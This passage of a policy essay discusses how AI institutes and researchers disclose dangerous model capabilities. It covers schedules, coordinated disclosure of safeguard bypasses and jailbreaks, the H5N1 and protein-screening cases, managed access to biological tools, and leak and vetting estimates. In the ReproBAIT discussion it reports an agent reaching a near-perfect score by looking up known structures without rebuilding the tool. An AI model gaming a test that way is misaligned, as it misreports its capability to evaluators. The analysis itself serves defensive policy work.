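An institute can avoid most of this by deciding what it will publish, and when, before it knows the results. It might commit to publishing a short report on each model it tests, with the same headings every time, within a set number of weeks of the model's release. For biology, it could commit to always leaving out the same things, including the name. Nobody could then learn anything from an omission, because the institute would have left out the same things whatever it found.

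AISI's practice only partly prevents readers from drawing conclusions from its silence. Its 2024 policy of publishing a selection, with no stated rule for choosing it, invites them to guess. The Trends Report is easier to defend because the UK government announced that it would become a regular publication. The cyber reports on named models have no public timetable, so readers can't tell what a gap means. When AISI published no full assessment of Kimi K3 after the weights came out, the reason could have been an alarming result, an unremarkable one or a shortage of staff. CAISI's halt to all its publishing reveals less about any particular model, since it covers good and bad results alike, but it also leaves defenders without warnings from CAISI.

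Charnock and colleagues see the same problem in reviews done only at a company's request, because companies may be more willing to request one when they expect a good result. A fixed schedule removes that choice, but they point out that the date may not fall when a review is most needed, and that a company that knows the date can tidy up beforehand. Advance notice matters less for an institute testing a finished model than for inspectors watching how a company behaves.

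A schedule also needs an exception for emergencies, since urgent findings shouldn't wait until the end of the quarter. Publishing alarming results early moves the institute towards the third row of the table, where silence is mildly reassuring. Such silence doesn't help a misuser find a dangerous model. It may make some defenders less careful, but only until the scheduled report appears.

The commitment would be hardest to keep when a biological test went well. The developer would want the result published under its model's name, customers would welcome it, and publication would do no direct harm. But if the institute agreed, readers would soon work out that a missing name meant a bad result.

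## Delayed disclosure and disclosure to selected readers

An institute that cuts details from a public warning can publish them later, or show them at once to people who could use them for defence. Software security researchers have long done both, through a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It works because somebody can usually write a patch. It is less obvious what would count as a patch when the finding is that a model can do something dangerous.

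### The ninety-day routine

When a researcher finds a flaw in a program, the routine typically goes like this:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and works out which versions have it. If several companies' products share it, a coordinating body, often a national cybersecurity agency, brings the others in.
3. The maker writes and tests a patch while everybody keeps quiet.
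4. The maker releases the patch and tells users to install it.
5. The researcher publishes the technical details, often a few weeks later so that users have had time to update.
6. If the deadline passes without a patch, the researcher publishes anyway.

The best-known deadline is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, sets it for Google as well as for other companies. If the maker releases a patch in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

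Without a deadline, a maker can put off the repair indefinitely, since its customers don't know about the flaw. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that publicity makes companies patch faster, and a deadline applies some of that pressure before the public learns of the flaw. A deadline also limits the damage if someone else found the flaw first. The secret attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied lasted ten months on average, and indefinite silence about the flaws would have helped those attackers.

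The right length of a delay depends partly on how long somebody else will take to find the same flaw, and that time is probably shrinking. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) reproduces an abstract by Melissa Hathaway, who argues that AI models now find exploitable flaws at a speed and scale that change the balance between finding and fixing. Two people who use the same model to search the same program may well find the same flaw in the same week. Repairs haven't sped up nearly as much, so software makers will want more time even as waiting becomes riskier.

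### What takes the place of the patch

When a model runs on its developer's computers, the closest equivalent to a software patch is a stronger safeguard. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model itself, such as refusal training, from external tools, such as classifiers. If a tester finds a way around either kind of safeguard, the developer can fix the weakness for every customer at once.

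*From bugs to bypasses*, which AISI wrote with Britain's NCSC and published in September 2025, examines how far the NCSC's approach to software flaws can help with bypasses, meaning techniques that get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently begun paying outsiders who reported bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, AISI and the NCSC thought such schemes could reduce the risk, just as vulnerability disclosure makes ordinary software safer. They also suggested principles for running the schemes, according to the trade magazine Professional Security, and warned that companies without the right arrangements might mishandle the reports.

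A bypass is like a software flaw in that the maker never intended it and wants it gone, whereas a capability is usually something customers pay for. A model that can find flaws for a thief can also find them for a bank, so its maker may restrict who can use that skill but will rarely want to remove it. Moonshot is a partial exception because it left cyber-related data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, though the model kept most of its predecessor's ability.

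Bypasses don't fit the routine perfectly either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a machine-learning model's behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's logic, so its weaknesses are often harder to identify precisely than those of ordinary software, but can be easy to exploit. A software maker can usually show that a patch removes a flaw, but a filter that blocks one version of a request may still miss a reworded one. Somebody should therefore repeat the test before treating the problem as fixed.

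*Position* (2024), a paper on reporting AI security problems, goes further and calls the attempt to adapt existing processes "doomed to fail". One unresolved difficulty it lists is who owns a vulnerability. For an open-weight model, the company that trained it, the companies that host it and anyone who posted a modified version can each fix only part of the problem.

What a delay can achieve therefore depends on where the model is:

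| Where the model is | What can take the place of the patch | What keeping the news quiet gains |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Better security and safeguards, or a later release | Time for the maker and selected defenders to prepare |
| On its maker's computers | Stronger filters, closed accounts, restricted access | Time to fix a weakness before novices hear of it |
| Open-weight, download still to come | A later release | Time for testers and defenders, if the maker agrees to wait |
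| Already downloaded | Only defences outside the model | Little, unless few people have noticed the capability |

According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), defenders have time to act before misuse begins only if misusers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. This rule explains the last row. Once people have downloaded the weights, the only protection left is misusers' ignorance of the capability, and for a model as well known as GLM-5.3, very little of that ignorance remained by the time the official assessments came out.

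Private disclosure also requires a way to reach the company. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argued that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, even though the companies can usually fix them once they know. A researcher who can't reach the company may post the finding publicly.

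Some researchers have copied the deadline anyway. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reports a finding about the safeguards of biological AI models. Before publishing it, the three researchers sent a draft to the safety teams of leading AI companies, to British, American and European government bodies, and to several biosecurity experts. They offered to delay publication, for example by up to 90 days, if the recipients needed time to deal with any concerns. This seems a good use of a deadline when nobody knows yet whether a fix exists, because the people who would have to make the fix can say how long they need.

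### Delaying the model instead of the news

Security researchers who find a software flaw normally keep it quiet until a patch is out. In August 2026, Z.ai reversed this order by announcing GLM-5.3's hacking scores and withholding the model's weights for two weeks. In principle this is attractive, because the warning reaches every organisation at risk, including the many that nobody would think to put on a private list, before anyone outside the company can download the model.

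Two weeks was too short for most of them to do much. Moody's estimates that organisations typically take three months to patch a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. Two weeks is long enough, though, to take an old system offline or tighten access to a critical one. The delay did little for the model's safeguards, which other people weakened within days of the download. Any benefit must therefore have come from what organisations outside Z.ai did with the time.

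Testers can also use such a gap, though UK AISI and CAISI ran only two tests in the week between Kimi K3's launch and their notice. A 90-day gap might have let the institutes run their full set of tests and large organisations act on the results before anyone could download the model.

However, only the developer can grant that time, and waiting puts it at a disadvantage if a rival releases first. A long delay also inconveniences legitimate users. Z.ai could accept a two-week delay and be seen to act responsibly, but a three-month delay would probably have meant releasing a model that competitors had already overtaken.

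### A clearinghouse for dangerous findings

O'Brien and colleagues drew up the most detailed plan for passing findings to selected readers first. They interviewed 66 experts from governments, companies, universities and research groups, and designed a system for the United States with three roles:

| Role | Who fills it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | AI companies, their contractors, independent researchers, government testers | Reports evidence of a dangerous capability |
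| Coordinator | Preferably an office in the US government | Collects reports, sorts them by urgency and passes on the serious ones |
| Defender | Agencies in charge of particular risks, AI companies, others such as cloud providers and DNA suppliers | Checks the finding and acts on it |

In their worked example, a company discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which tells CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Government agencies then work with the company to find weaknesses in power, water and other systems and get them patched. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model and uses it to attack the same systems, with almost no success.

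The example is plausible up to the last step. AISI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones suggest that defenders should not count on having a year. Project Glasswing, the closest real equivalent, has also found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. Planners would do better to assume that the hostile state arrives after five months, when a third of the repairs are done.

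O'Brien and colleagues list reasons a company might not report: the government could leak its trade secrets, its reputation could suffer, and its testers could face legal trouble. Someone who got a model to reveal nuclear secrets might break the law by receiving them, and someone who checked whether a model could design an illegal drug might have to make the drug. Employees and contractors had no whistleblower protection when the plan appeared in 2024. If definitions are vague, a company unsure what it must report may report everything to avoid blame, leaving the coordinator with too much paperwork.

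The plan also lacks a deadline, which is what makes the software routine work. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that nobody reporting a dangerous capability had a set deadline, and that evaluators and companies had no way to settle disagreements about a finding. Without a deadline, the clearinghouse's coordinator could withhold a finding for a year, and the defenders it left out might never know.

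The plan relied on an executive order that required developers to give the government certain test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a coordinator today would depend mostly on what companies chose to send.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, pay more attention to which reader gets which information. They would have developers report three kinds:

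- Governments alone learn how companies build and use their models, including training runs in progress, because much of this is commercially sensitive.
- Governments, other developers and independent experts learn about risks, including dangerous capabilities, test results, accidents and near misses.
- The same three groups learn about safeguards and internal procedures, including occasions when these failed.

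A developer receives reports only if it contributes them. This rule gives companies a reason to join and stops rivals from collecting others' safety research without sharing their own. But it may exclude the companies whose safeguards most need improving. A Chinese developer of open-weight models is unlikely to send its test results to Washington, so it would not learn how others had fixed a weakness that its own model shares.

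The categories are hard to separate. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a technique for making models follow instructions, which reduces risk but also makes a model better. A company that tells its competitors about such a technique gives away product secrets along with safety advice.

Kolt and colleagues ask that any government agency receiving reports be able to keep secrets, understand the technical content and act on it impartially. They admit that governments will need time and talent to develop these abilities. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies each receive the reports in their own field, which would also limit how many people see any one finding.

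### Bird flu, and nobody to hold the details

In 2011 two research groups separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people, so both papers alarmed officials.

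That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Meanwhile, officials were to find a way to give the complete papers to people with a legitimate need for them, such as health officials watching for the same changes in wild viruses.

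No system existed for sharing the full papers only with selected readers. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, check applicants in dozens of countries, and keep hundreds of recipients from passing the papers on. Export controls were another obstacle, because they generally exempt published research but may cover a paper that only selected readers can see. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could create such a system fast enough to make redaction workable for these two papers, and they favoured publishing both in full after a delay.

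On 30 March the board reversed itself and voted in favor of publishing revised versions of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The lack of a sharing system was only one reason for the board's decision. The board had also seen new data and clearer manuscripts, which suggested that Fouchier's virus was less deadly than many had feared and that the findings were more useful for spotting a natural outbreak. A good sharing system might not have changed the result, but it would have preserved the option the board had originally asked for. Without such a system, the board had to choose between telling everyone and leaving out health officials in the countries where the virus was circulating.

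### Somebody to hold the details

Thirteen years later, a team led by Microsoft researchers had the system ready before it published. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could alter dangerous sequences enough for some DNA-screening software to miss them. Much as a security researcher would with a software flaw, they had told officials and the makers of screening software privately, helped to develop improvements, and published after several screening systems had become better at catching such sequences.

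Some of the team's data and tools would have helped someone test or get round the screening. According to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds this material and offers access in tiers. Researchers must say who they are and what they need it for, and IBBIS decides whether to grant the request.

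The case combines all the methods of limited disclosure: private notice first, a delay until most of the repair was done, then publication of the main finding, with the rest available only to vetted readers. It was also easier than the bird flu case because screening software can be improved in months, fairly few companies needed to act, and the withheld material was of little interest to anyone who doesn't work on screening. In the bird flu case, a health ministry in 2012 needed the details that the board wanted to cut.

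It will be hard to tell whether the arrangement has kept the material safe, because a copy can reach the wrong person without leaving a public trace.

### Controlling the tool as well as the news

Developers can also limit access to the dangerous tool itself to selected users. Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, propose four risk levels for AI tools trained on biological data. Developers would release only tools at the lowest level in full to everyone. For the other three, users would have to show a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks at each higher level.

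How the developer provides the tool matters as much as its level. Carter and Butchello would allow easier checks for a tool that stays on the developer's own computers than for one that users download. Easier checks would let in more people, such as a scientist at a small laboratory who couldn't meet strict requirements. They consider fairness to legitimate users as important as security, and ask for criteria that are public and the same for everyone.

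Leading AI companies already do something similar. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users who want their models' advanced capabilities. Specialised biological tools are much less guarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 such tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. It also cites a study that judged 23% of the best-performing tools to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open and free to download, which is about one in seven of the best-performing tools.

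Vetting users does little good if people can build the tool themselves. Carter and Butchello note that a skilled person with the code, the training data and enough computing power can produce an equivalent copy. They think releasing the code and data but withholding the trained model can still work when the computing power is too expensive. The test of coding agents that AISI published with the biosecurity group SecureBio in October 2026 is directly relevant to this.

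*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI models could rebuild selected functions of three biological tools. Each model had 12 hours, one graphics processor, training data and no internet access. It worked from either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, and made three attempts under each condition. The scores below are averages across the four models, and 100% means that the copy did as well as the original on one chosen measure.

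| Tool | Is the original withheld? | Score from abstract | Score from full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs small molecules | Yes | 100.9% | 99.8% | $12.73 |
| Designs protein sequences | No | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 |
| Generates protein structures | No | No clear success | No clear success | $31.24 |

The agents failed at the third and most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but its program looked up known structures and returned them. Claude Opus 5 scored about 60% in its best attempts, but its structures lacked a feature found in nearly all of the original tool's structures. The time limit may partly explain these failures, since the original training code also scored zero when the testers ran it for 12 hours.

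These results weaken the case for keeping code secret, and especially the case for partial disclosure. Agents that saw the whole paper instead of a single paragraph scored fewer than eight points higher on the protein-sequence tool and did no better in any useful way on the molecule designer. Leaving a few details out of a paper would hardly have slowed them. An agent's maker can provide some protection by having it refuse such work, as Claude Fable 5 did. But Kimi K3, which anyone can download, averaged 92% on the protein-sequence tool with the full paper.

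The test falls far short of showing that managed access is useless. Only one of the three tools was really withheld, and it was the simplest. That tool was scored on the share of its designs that were chemically valid molecules, a measure with hardly any room for better or worse results. For the two public tools, the agents may have been remembering code from their training. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts on the protein-sequence designer, but in only 3 of 24 on the withheld tool.

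The testers also supplied the training data, which a real misuser would have to find. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that control over data deserves more attention, and their results support that. If an agent can write the code for $20, a developer who wants to restrict a dangerous tool should probably guard the data first and worry less about how much of the method the paper describes.

### Leaks, exclusions and the calendar

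The more people receive a private warning, the more useful it is and the sooner it leaks. If each recipient has a chance *p* of leaking it during the embargo, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the methods, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. These figures are invented, but the pattern is a good reason to send methods to ten people and a general warning to everyone. A recipient's contractors count too, as Anthropic found when a group of hobbyists gained access to Mythos through a contractor.

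A leak can leave defenders worse off than either secrecy or publication, because it alerts misusers without reaching most of the potential victims. In the earlier cyberattack example, publication left 0.77 of the original harm and private notice left 0.85. If the private notice leaks and attracts as many new attackers as publication would have, it leaves 1.1 × 0.85, or about 0.94. The institute should therefore have a public version ready from the first day and release it as soon as it has good reason to think the warning has leaked.

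Some exclusions are unavoidable, but they repeatedly affect small companies, volunteer programmers and poorer countries, which seldom have a contact at an AI institute. Bird flu shows how this can damage cooperation as well as safety. Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples with the World Health Organization in 2007 because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Countries had agreed on fairer terms only months before the dispute over the two papers began, and withholding the results from the countries that supplied the viruses could have damaged that agreement.

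Vetting also turns away many honest people, because they far outnumber the dangerous applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and ten mean harm. A check that catches 90% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others refuses about 500 legitimate users, stops nine misusers and admits one. Refusing that many legitimate users may be justified for material that could help cause a pandemic, but it is harder to justify for a hacking model when anyone can download its rivals. Vetting is weakest against states, which can put forward a real scientist with a real university address.

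Somebody has to pay for managing access for as long as the material stays dangerous. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment for this purpose. A volunteer group that builds a risky tool has no such money, so Carter and Butchello want research funders to provide free or cheap hosting for developers who manage access properly.

For cyber findings, the tightest limit on delayed disclosure is how soon open-weight models catch up. Suppose an institute finds a dangerous capability in a closed model on the day the model is released, and tells only selected defenders for 90 days. If open-weight models catch up 4 to 7 months after the release, as AISI's July estimate implies, everyone else has one to four months to prepare after the public warning. An organisation that then takes three months to patch will finish a month early if the lag is seven months, but two months late if it is four. The same 90-day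 delay was safer in 2025, when the lag was longer.

A 90-day embargo is too rigid for AI models. The embargo could end when the problem is fixed, the deadline passes, a credible leak occurs, or an open-weight model that can do the same thing is released, whichever comes first. The open-weight release needs the most attention because that model's developer may give two weeks' notice or none.
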